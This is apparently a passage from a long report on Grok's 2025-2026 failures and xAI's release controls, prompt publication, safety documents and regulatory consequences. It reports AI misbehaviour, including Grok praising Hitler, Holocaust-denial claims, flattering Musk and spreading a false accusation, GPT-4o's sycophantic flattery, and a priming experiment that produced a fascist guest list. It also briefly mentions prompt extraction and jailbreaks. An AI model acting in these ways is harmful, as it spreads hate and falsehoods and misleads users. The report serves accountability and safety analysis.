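Earlier fine-tuning could still have contributed. *Conditional misalignment* studied remedies for emergent misalignment, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data. Treated models could look safe in normal tests but misbehave when a question contained cues from the harmful training. If xAI had once trained Grok on material with such side effects, the old instructions might have contained cues that brought them out. This would fit the fact that the bot misbehaved while the private app did not. However, there is no evidence of such training, and a model with generally weak safeguards would fit the facts just as well.

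A model can also give extremist answers without harmful training or an instruction to do so. In one case from *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026), researchers showed a model examples containing numbers that neo-Nazis use as codes, including 88 and 1488, and asked it to choose 20 guests for a dinner party. All the guests it named were fascists, including Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels, except for one entry it marked as a joke. After completing the list, it identified the numbers as hate symbols, apologised and refused to continue.

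Of these experiments, this one most resembles the "Cindy Steinberg" thread, where Grok may have picked up a neo-Nazi code from posts that its search returned. The model in the experiment objected to its own list without any complaint from a user, whereas Grok admitted naming the wrong woman and then went back to Jewish surnames. The model in the experiment may have been better trained, but the lines in Grok's prompt that encouraged it to offend may also explain the difference.

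### The Anti-Defamation League's comparison and a later test

In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) published its first AI Index, which compares how six models handle antisemitic and extremist content. Its staff used more than 25,000 chats across 37 topics, and both people and AI systems judged the answers, according to Jewish Insider (2026). The topics fell into three groups: traditional claims about Jews, such as that they control the media; hostility to Zionists or Zionism; and extremist narratives and conspiracy theories, some of which overlap with antisemitism.

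Tom's Guide reports in *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* that Claude scored highest of six models, with 80 points out of 100, and Grok lowest, with 21. The others were ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. All six were generally better at rebutting old claims about Jews than at dealing with anti-Zionist or extremist material.

The summary in Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism* gives 4,181 chats per model between August and October 2025, which matches the total. ADL tested the models with survey questions, open questions, multi-step conversations, document summaries and images. Grok often recognised bias in the survey questions but scored zero in several other parts, so its average does not show the large difference between formats.

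xAI had deleted the restored lines by 12 July, but Grok was still poor at countering antisemitism weeks later. In the dispute over July, this supports the suspicion that its training, or the rest of its instructions, left it weaker than its competitors. But ADL was measuring whether a model detects and rebuts hateful content, which is a higher standard than not producing any. A model may lose points for summarising an extremist document without comment, even if it praised no one. Some of the score also depends on ADL's views about anti-Zionism, which not everyone shares.

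Morgan Clark, who helps lead ADL's research on technology, said in an interview for Jewish Louisville's *You can't always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism* that the research "doesn't answer why some models did better than others". She suggested, as a hypothesis, that Claude's score might reflect Anthropic's attention to safety.

Grok did far better in a narrower test from September 2026. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six systems with questions about Nazism, asked sometimes by a neutral user and sometimes by one who thought history judged the Nazis "way too harshly". The researchers then pressed for a clear answer. On a scale where 10 was the strongest condemnation, every answer that Grok, GPT, Claude and Gemma gave the sympathetic user scored 10. So did 99 per cent of DeepSeek's answers and 81 per cent of Mistral's. No answer from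 any system scored below the midpoint.

This is reassuring about direct questions, which were also Grok's strength in ADL's surveys. But on 8 July 2025, Grok condemned Hitler in some threads while praising him in others. The September researchers varied the user's opinions and the pressure on the model but not the operator's instructions, so they did not recreate the conditions in which Grok had failed.

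## Which release controls xAI had, promised and lacked

Good training makes a model harder to push into praising Hitler, but an operator can also check each change to the model's instructions before and after users see the results. Software companies commonly use six such release controls. The invented instruction "Mention the new parking charges in every reply" illustrates what each would catch.

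- Approval by a second person: a colleague reads the line before it goes live and asks what parking has to do with recipes. This catches bad ideas and edits made in secret, but not effects that the wording doesn't reveal.
- Tests against a fixed set of questions: software puts the same questions to the bot before and after the change. Parking charges in a recipe would stand out at once. An instruction to match the tone of a thread would pass unless the set included some hostile threads.
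- Release to a small share of users first: if one reply in a hundred uses the new text, a fault that the tests missed does about a hundredth of the harm.
- Live monitoring: staff or software watch the posted replies for sudden changes, such as one subject turning up everywhere.
- Quick reversal: the operator goes back to the last good version, ideally without having to work out first which part is at fault.
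- A public log: outsiders can read each change and connect it with strange replies. This usually helps only after release.

### How the controls fared in four changes

The table lists the status of these controls for each of the four changes of 2025. "Failed" means that xAI says it had the control, but the fault got past it or outlasted it. "Not known" means that xAI has disclosed too little to tell.

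| Control | February edit | 14 May edit | 6 July edit | 7 July code update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval | Failed | Failed | Not known | Not known |
| Fixed test questions | Not known | Not known | Not known | Failed or absent |
| Small share of users first | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Live monitoring | Not known | Failed | Not known | Failed |
| Quick reversal | Held | Held | Held | Failed |
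| Public log | Absent | Absent | Held | Failed |

Almost half of the entries are unknown. Whoever got around the review in May could also have skipped any tests, so we can't judge the tests' quality from that episode. But xAI never called the July code update unauthorised, so if the company tested such updates, this one passed. xAI later announced new pre-release checks, which suggests that the old ones were limited.

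xAI published the lines of 6 July itself and brought back a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers on 15 July, so somebody with authority presumably approved them. A second reader is little help when the company wants the line. Testing might have helped, and Zvi wrote that even on the most generous reading xAI should have tried such a change out first. Whether it did is unknown.

The entries on monitoring rely on xAI's own statements. In May it promised a team to handle bad answers that its automated systems had missed, so it evidently had such systems. They did not stop the bot from bringing up South Africa for hours in replies about baseball and cats. A simple count of how often replies mentioned the country would probably have shown the jump, since it rarely comes up in such threads.

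xAI could reverse a change as long as it knew which text to remove, but on 8 July it didn't. Staff saw bad answers in the morning, removed a line from the published instructions that xAI later left off its list of causes, and switched the bot off at 3:13 pm. The bot therefore stayed on for at least three hours after they noticed the problem. With a complete copy of Monday's code and instructions, they could have restored that version first and looked for the cause later.

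### What the May promises could have done in July

None of the three May promises could have prevented the July failure, and only the round-the-clock team could have shortened it. The update went live at about 11 pm in California, when it was morning in Poland, and users there soon received obscene replies. By xAI's account, staff noticed bad answers only on the morning of 8 July. A team watching at all hours, and in languages besides English, might have caught the fault overnight, before the "Cindy Steinberg" exchange. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the team existed by then, how many people it had or whether it could switch the bot off.

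xAI's promise to stop unreviewed edits addressed the May fault. Review would not have caught the old text, because reviewers usually read a diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes, rather than the whole program.

If the retired instructions were still stored in an old file, and the code loaded them only for a feature xAI had dropped, an engineer tidying the code could have reactivated them by changing that rule. The diff would show one changed condition and none of the eleven instructions. A prompt reviewer would have nothing to read, since the prompt file hadn't changed, and a code reviewer could approve the change in good faith. xAI has not said whether this happened, but any update that appends stored text can hide that text from reviewers in the same way.

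To catch such a fault, the operator has to check the full text that the model would receive. Software can assemble that text, compare its fixed parts with the approved wording and block the release if they differ. This check doesn't require judging whether a line is dangerous, so eleven extra instructions would have failed it even if all of them had been harmless.

Test questions could also have caught the restored lines if xAI had run them through the whole bot and included abusive threads. After the failure, xAI ran a test of this kind using the posts that had triggered the bad answers. Such tests would still have missed some cases. If the remark about the Steinberg surname came from posts that Grok found on X that morning, a fixed set of questions written a month earlier could not have included those posts.

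A gradual release would have limited the damage from whatever the tests missed. According to the letter from the U.S. Senate, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi phrase more than 100 times in an hour. If only one reply in a hundred had used the new code, the phrase would have appeared roughly once in that hour. A single reply is easy to overlook, so a gradual release is of little use unless somebody reads the output.

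### What the prompt repository can prove

xAI kept the promise to publish its prompts, at least at first. In mid-July Willison (2025) could follow even the addition of three words to an instruction. The log had shown its value on 6 July as well, when journalists could read the new lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims.

On 10 July the same log led Willison to the wrong lines because it was incomplete. It had never included the lines xAI later blamed.

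A GitHub repository is a dated record of uploaded files. It can show that a given wording existed by a given day, but not that the bot was using that wording or that it was using nothing else. Staff may upload a file late or leave one out. In July, code gave the bot additional text that wasn't in the published file.

Willison recommended updating the repository automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt, and called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job". Automatic publication would remove the delays and the forgotten files, but it would still have missed the July lines if it copied only the template. To include those lines, xAI would have to publish the standing instructions as the model receives them, after the code has processed them. Even then, readers would have to trust xAI's software unless an independent auditor could compare the published text with the company's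 internal records.

Asking Grok for its prompt is not a reliable way to see it. Babuschkin wrote, in a post he later deleted, that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked of Grok. But Willison reported that in July 2025 an anonymous user found that Grok 4 Heavy would not display its prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate block, then added that it might be a fault in the interface, which seemed unable to show certain formatting marks.

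The published prompts now look badly out of date. According to its GitHub page, xAI last updated the prompt repository on 18 November 2025, but was still updating other projects there on 10 September 2026. Between those dates it released Grok 4.20, whose safety report dates from April 2026, and Grok 4.5, which *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists among the new models of July 2026. It is hard to believe that xAI has not changed a single prompt since November 2025, given that it changed Grok's political instructions at least four times in ten days in July 2025.

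The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, still credits xAI with "regularly" releasing its prompts. But it dates the last update to December 2025, six months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. GitHub's November date is more reliable, and with either date the gap is too long to call the releases regular.

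Outsiders have started to fill the gap. *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection, includes instructions for Grok 4.2. Readers can't be sure that the model copied the leaked text accurately, an uncertainty that official publication was supposed to remove. xAI had also invited the public to comment on its changes, but the *grok-prompts* listing on SourcePulse, a site that tracks public code, showed that the repository had gone six months without an update and gave the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive".

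xAI was still more open than most of its competitors. Of the nine companies in the summer index, only Anthropic and xAI had published any prompts for their deployed models. Anthropic's set is incomplete too, because it leaves out the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use.

### How OpenAI missed a model that flattered its users

In April 2025, three weeks before the "white genocide" replies, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or much too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

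The cause was in the model's training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI had most of the controls that xAI may have lacked. Before release, it ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, as well as safety tests, mainly for harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old version.

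OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and trial users seemed to like the new model. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the good figures over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began to restore the old model, which took about 24 hours. On 8 July xAI could edit the prompt or switch the bot off, but it could not restore an earlier version.

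The report promised several changes:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, can now block a launch even when the measurements look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who agree to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and list their known weaknesses.

These are also promises, and outsiders can easily check only the last one. But OpenAI's report describes the process that failed and the decision to overrule the testers, while xAI's statements never gave such an account of its own releases. In his own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison wrote that he had found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", and he compared this one to a good report on a service failure.

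OpenAI was less open about its instructions and didn't publish its system prompts. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its prompt, once while the faulty update was live and once after OpenAI withdrew it (Fortune, 2025). He believed the differences between the two versions could explain some of the flattery, but nobody could check his texts against an official version.

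A trial with real users might not have prevented the July posts either. One of the instructions restored that month was to be engaging, and if xAI had judged a trial by how many people liked or answered the replies, those in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" might have scored well. Someone has to decide in advance which answers are unacceptable, however popular they are.

### xAI's safety documents

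xAI released Grok 4 without a model card the day after the Hitler posts. A model card, which many companies call a system card, describes how a developer tested a model and what it found. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, calls such reports an industry standard. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described the omission as "reckless".

Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint. In Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he joked that even DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with weak safeguards, "at least sometimes requires jailbreak", meaning a trick to get past its training. Both men work for competitors of xAI, and competitors had lapses too. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro months late. But xAI's card was indeed missing, as Willison, who works for neither company, had also noticed.

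A model card for Grok 4 would not have prevented the July posts, because the bot was running Grok 3 and the trigger was a change in its instructions. But it could have shown outsiders whether xAI tested its models with hostile threads or slanted prompts.

xAI had been working on a general safety policy since the start of the year. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to measure, for example, how well Grok answered practical questions about viruses, and to set a limit on its score. The limit in the draft was "X%", with 15 per cent as an example, and xAI intended to choose the real figures later.

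The finished Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August 2025, covers two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. It outlines thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" (xAI, 2025), which commits the company to very little. xAI published its first model card at about the same time.

In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety policies, focused on one of the framework's rules. The rule was meant to guard against models with aims of their own, and it let xAI release a model that was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The blog objected mainly that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic failures the rule was supposed to prevent, so a stricter limit would not help much.

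Later versions of the framework are more detailed. In the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework of 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) sorts the behaviour it tests into three groups: how easily people can abuse the model, bad tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities that could help an attacker. xAI (2025) also states that the framework complies with California's law on transparency in advanced AI. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) adopts terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

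xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) applies this approach to a model. It reports tests for malicious use and loss of control, and for abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These are serious dangers, but they are some distance from what happened in 2025. The user who asked "Who is this lady?" had no malicious purpose, and Grok had not escaped anyone's control. It was following instructions that its operator had given it by mistake. The tests for abuse come closest, since many users did try to get Hitler jokes out of the bot.

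The European code may be more useful for prompts. xAI has signed the code's safety and security chapter, under which companies agree to provide a model's system prompt in a report on the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) quotes the provision. A report written at a model's release would still miss later changes to the prompt unless xAI updated the report each time.

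### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) placed xAI fourth of eight companies, and the next index, in summer 2026, placed it seventh of nine.

| Area | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- |
| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
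| Information sharing | C | D |
| Overall (out of about 4) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

No grade improved, even though xAI had since published a new framework and another system card. The summer reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index lists progress for six companies but none for xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral.

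These grades are rough. Seven experts each weighted the evidence in their own way, and the institute keeps their individual marks confidential. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have lost marks for practices it has but doesn't describe. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the latest framework appeared. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies had weakened important commitments, so xAI's competitors were not all improving.

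The index also rates a company as a whole and gives much of the weight to catastrophic risks. The *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, is narrower and more relevant to the events of 2025. Its reviewers tested Grok through the phone app, the website and the @grok account on X, so they saw the bot with xAI's instructions and software in place. In January 2026 they rated the overall risk "Unacceptable", citing failures of safety and content moderation and poor age checks.

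## What governments and customers did, and Grok's record to late 2026

On 9 July 2025, the day after the @grok bot praised Hitler, a Turkish court blocked some of its posts and a Polish minister asked the European Commission to investigate it. The Turkish order took effect quickly, but the Commission's case was still open in December 2026.

### The Turkish court orders

Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace issued the order to block the posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). The posts had insulted President Erdogan, modern Turkey's founder Atatürk and religious values, mostly in answer to questions in Turkish. Such insults are crimes punishable by up to four years in prison, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Prosecutors sought the block under Turkey's internet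 law, citing a threat to public order.

The Turkish court's order covered only certain Grok posts, though The Independent's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025) described a ban on the whole chatbot. Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, put the number of posts at about 50. A minister said that Turkey had not imposed a total ban but would do so if necessary. The Ankara chief prosecutor also opened a criminal investigation, but no result is publicly known.

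In September 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, the strictest order against the bot. Bianet reports that the court acted under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, which lets courts restrict content to protect national security and public order. The account was still accessible when bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* reported the ruling, and nobody had enforced the order by August 2026, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*.

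The same article lists 12 other posts that Turkish courts have blocked, in four cases. They repeated allegations about officials and politicians, such as favouritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation and fake diplomas, and none seems to have been an obscene insult. The first case supposedly dates from February 2025, which is odd, since users could not tag the bot until March. The lawyer Faruk Çayır warned that stopping an AI system from answering on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship. His warning has some force, because Turkish courts have blocked both abuse and reports of possible corruption. Blocking posts one at a time also does nothing about the cause, and it didn't oblige xAI to explain how the old instructions had returned.

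### Poland's complaint and the European case

Poland invoked the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. The DSA requires very large platforms to look for and reduce "systemic risks" in their own services, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital minister, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, and asked her to open an investigation and prevent "further abuses of the fundamental rights of EU citizens", according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. Tar (2025), in *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe*, reported that he complained of offensive answers and of systemic risks to fundamental rights.

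The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, immediately said that Grok was part of X, so X had to assess the risks it posed (Euronews, 2025). But the Commission took ten weeks to send X formal questions about the antisemitic posts of mid-2025, doing so on 19 September, according to IT-Online. In December the Commission fined X 120 million euros under the DSA for reasons unrelated to Grok: deceptive design, poor transparency in advertising and restricting researchers' access to data.

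The European Commission opened a formal case over Grok only on 26 January 2026, after the bot had produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok's functions to EU users. SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* lists the articles at issue, including Articles 34 and 35, which contain the duties to assess and reduce risks. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report before adding Grok functions that critically changed the platform's risks.

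It is unclear how much the July posts matter in this case. Regnier mentioned antisemitic content as well as the images when he explained why the Commission was acting, and Virkkunen said it was also analysing risks beyond the image feature, according to Euronews (2026). But the announcement focused on illegal images, and the Commission could find against X on those without ruling on the praise of Hitler.

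The European Commission announced in a post that X had to keep all internal documents and data about Grok's features until the end of 2026. If the investigators ask for these records, they could learn things about July that the public doesn't know, such as when xAI retired the old instructions and what its tests had covered.

In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct violations of the DSA (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). That did not settle the Grok case, which *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treated as undecided on 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk.

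X might reply that Grok was a separate company's product. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. If she is right, the Commission can prove a breach from X's own reports without deciding which of Grok's posts were illegal. The omission also matters for the events of 2025, because an honest assessment of Grok would have had to consider what happens when someone changes its instructions.

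Since Poland complained, X has announced that it is moving to a recommendation system based on Grok, and the Commission has extended an older investigation to include it, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. A fault in such a system could change which posts people see, and users would find that much harder to notice than a strange reply.

### Letters from Congress

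The US Senate's task force on antisemitism wrote to xAI, and a bipartisan group of House members wrote to Musk. The United States has no general law against hate speech that they could accuse the company of breaking, and a company can ignore a letter unless a committee follows it with a subpoena. xAI is not known to have replied publicly, and neither letter led to a published account of what had gone wrong.

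### Customers in Washington

The Hitler posts led the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, to cancel its planned arrangement to give staff access to Grok. In September 2025 it signed a new agreement that lets federal agencies use Grok for unclassified work until March 2027, for a nominal 42 cents. The GSA presented this as part of a programme to give agencies cheap access to leading AI models, and it had similar deals with xAI's competitors. The GSA did not make the agreement conditional on a public explanation of the July failure.

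On 14 July, two days after xAI's apology, the Defense Department announced contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, worth up to $200 million each. It said it wanted to use the most advanced commercial models for national security. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that September. She asked why the department had chosen a company whose chatbot produced misinformation and antisemitic posts, and whether Musk had benefited unfairly from his time in government.

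Hegseth gave another reason in January 2026, when he announced at SpaceX that Grok would join the military's classified and unclassified networks. He said the department's AI would work "without ideological constraints" and would "not be woke". He was praising Grok for much the same quality xAI had sought when it told the bot not to fear offending people. In the two days before his speech, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok over the sexualised images.

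In June 2026 court filings revealed that the military had used a government version of Grok during operations against Iran. It ran in the Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. His figures cover Maven as a whole, so they don't show what Grok contributed to any strike or how often people corrected it.

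The July posts are weak evidence of how Grok performs in such a system, which uses different instructions and doesn't copy the tone of users' posts on X. They are better evidence of the supplier's release controls. A military customer can protect itself by testing each version and approving every change, as long as it controls the software and the instructions. The public doesn't know whether the Pentagon has that control. By September 2026, the Pentagon had also made a version of Grok available to its personnel on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform.

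### Praise of Musk and other false answers

Grok's next notable failure in text came in September 2025, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Grok named a Canadian man as the killer, repeating a claim that had started with an account impersonating a television station. The man deleted his social media account because people who believed the claim were harassing him. Material Grok had found on X probably caused the error, and may also have caused its earlier comments on the name "Steinberg", although this time Grok repeated a false claim rather than a slur.

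On 17 November xAI released Grok 4.1, and within days users found that Grok had begun flattering Musk. It ranked him above the basketball player LeBron James "in holistic fitness" and said he could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Users then competed to find the most absurd question, and Grok told one of them that Musk would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick the model.

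Musk's explanation fits the later jokes better than the early comparisons, because asking whether he or James is fitter doesn't push the model towards Musk. No instruction to praise him has been found, and the timing suggests that the new model was at fault, but outsiders couldn't distinguish this from the effect of an unpublished change to the prompt. If the company fixed the problem with a new instruction, it didn't publish it, since it last updated its public prompts two days before the praise became news.

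Before releasing Grok 4.1, xAI also used a control it had not claimed to have in July. For two weeks it quietly gave the new model to some users and had people compare answers without knowing which version had written them. xAI reported that they preferred the new model, but OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o had passed a similar trial. Asking Grok a few questions about Musk, with an agreed limit on acceptable praise, would have been a more useful test here.

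### The Auschwitz answer and the French inquiry

In the same week, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and not for mass executions, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The Nazis murdered about a million Jews at Auschwitz, most of them with Zyklon B. The Auschwitz Memorial drew attention to the reply, and Grok later called it an error and gave accurate answers about the camp.

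Grok was replying under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier. As on 8 July, a hostile thread may have shaped its answer. But xAI did not announce a cause, and there is too little evidence to tell whether it was the thread, the new model or an instruction. The answer was far worse than Grok's posts in May questioning the number of Holocaust victims.

Holocaust denial is a crime in France under the Gayssot Act of 1990, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros. Government ministers and human rights groups reported Grok's November reply to prosecutors in Paris, who added it to an investigation of X they had opened in July over its algorithm and the suspected fraudulent extraction of data. The prosecutors said they would examine how the AI worked. They acted on the November reply, though some accounts link the inquiry to Grok's answer in May.

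In February 2026 investigators searched X's offices in Paris with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. By then the inquiry also covered sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said this would not stop them. No court is known to have ruled on the Auschwitz answer.

Criminal law normally punishes people for what they chose to publish, and nobody at xAI appears to have chosen these words. Turkey avoided this difficulty by blocking posts, but prosecutors in this inquiry would probably have to show that someone at the company was legally responsible for the account's posts, or knew of the risk and accepted it. xAI's internal records would matter for that too.

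### The sexualised images

From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and the bot posted the results publicly. The Decoder cites estimates of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, more than a week after the posts began. Vergnolle puts the number of images showing child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. The Commission refers more cautiously to "content that may amount to" such material, in a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

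Users asked for these images, but the main cause was xAI's decision to build a tool that altered photographs of strangers on request and published the results. Reviewing changes to the prompt might have prevented the May posts, but it would not have helped here, because the feature worked as planned. xAI needed to refuse such requests from the start, or at least monitor the output and switch the feature off within hours.

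xAI may not have had the staff. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that xAI's team for preventing serious harm had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is correct, it also casts doubt on the round-the-clock team that xAI promised in May, because two or three people can't monitor an account at all hours. Other employees may have shared the work, however.

X first limited the tool to paying subscribers and later announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A Commission official told reporters that these measures had not convinced the Commission. Reporters could still get such pictures from Grok after the later announcement.

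Blocking the service got a faster response than investigating it. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines cut off access to Grok in January, and all three had restored it by 1 February after receiving promises or new safeguards. The Commission was still investigating ten months after it opened its case. But blocking a service also cuts off people who use it properly, and the government has to rely on the company's account of what has changed. Investigators can demand documents, which should give them a better picture of the controls, but the findings are useful only if the investigation ends soon enough for someone to act on them.

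The EU has also banned AI tools that undress people, with effect from the beginning of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that more laws are the answer while the Commission has yet to enforce the existing one, and X's failure to mention Grok in three annual reports supports her view. But the ban at least means that officials don't have to argue about systemic risk when a tool's purpose is plain. It would not apply to anything Grok wrote in May or July 2025.

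### Failures in 2026

The known text failures from 2026 are less dramatic. On 3 April, two days before an election for governor of Kyoto, Grok wrote on X that a Kyoto Shimbun poll had the incumbent and a challenger tied. The newspaper's article had the incumbent ahead. An observer of the election traced the error to an account that supported the challenger. If so, the cause was again the bot's search and its reliance on what it found. A voter would have found this error harder to recognise than praise of Hitler.

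In July a researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's tool for programmers, was uploading users' entire code repositories to the company, including passwords and files that users had told it not to open. The fault was in the tool's software rather than the model's output, and it occurred even when users had switched off the setting that shares data for training. xAI stopped the uploads the same day by changing a setting on its servers, and Musk promised to delete the data.

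In 2026 there was no known repeat of July 2025, when Grok suddenly posted extremist replies in many threads. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the release controls improved, since a company can go a long time without a rare accident, and small failures in public replies are easy to miss.

### Whether xAI would have to report such an incident now

Two laws in force by late 2026 require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A developer must normally tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days about a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

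- Someone gains access to the model weights, changes them or steals them without authority, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

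Neither 2025 episode would qualify. The unauthorized edit on 14 May changed the prompt, not the weights, and nobody is known to have been injured. The 7 July episode was an accident caused by a code update to xAI's own software.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, less than four weeks after the Hitler posts, and the Commission has been able to impose fines under them since August 2026. Providers of models with "systemic risk", including any trained with more than a set amount of computing power, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

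A regulator could argue that a bot breaches such obligations if it recommends camps for Jews while posting on a very large platform, since the DSA requires X to reduce risks to dignity and to freedom from discrimination. xAI could answer that this duty falls on the platform, not the model's developer, and that bans on hate speech come mostly from national law. Both arguments are reasonable, and no published decision settles the matter. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the code of practice, which gives companies 15 days to make a first report on a breach of this kind. But the code deals mainly with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so a company might not consider offensive posts an incident.

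The DSA does not fill the gap. It requires X to report on its risks every year, and before adding any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Nobody at xAI planned to restore the old instructions, so there was no new function to assess in advance, and an annual report could arrive many months after the posts.

Even a report under the AI Act would go to officials, who don't have to publish it. If a code update caused another incident like the one on the night of 7 July, the public would still depend on screenshots and whatever xAI chose to disclose.

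## What the incidents show about the safety record of AI assistants

The deployment record of AI assistants is the history of their harms and failures in public use. Grok's posts of May and July 2025 are part of that record, but how heavily they count, and against whom, depends on what caused them.

### Three causes

According to xAI, someone changed Grok's live prompt in February and May 2025 without the approval the company required. The code update of 7 July was a faulty release, because it accidentally restored old instructions and xAI never called it unauthorised. The lines xAI published on 6 July about biased media and politically incorrect claims look like deliberate steering, because they addressed complaints Musk had made in June.

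A company can prevent unapproved edits by limiting who can change the live prompt, and it can catch a faulty release by testing what the model receives. These measures don't restrain an owner who wants a change, because the people who would have to object work for him.

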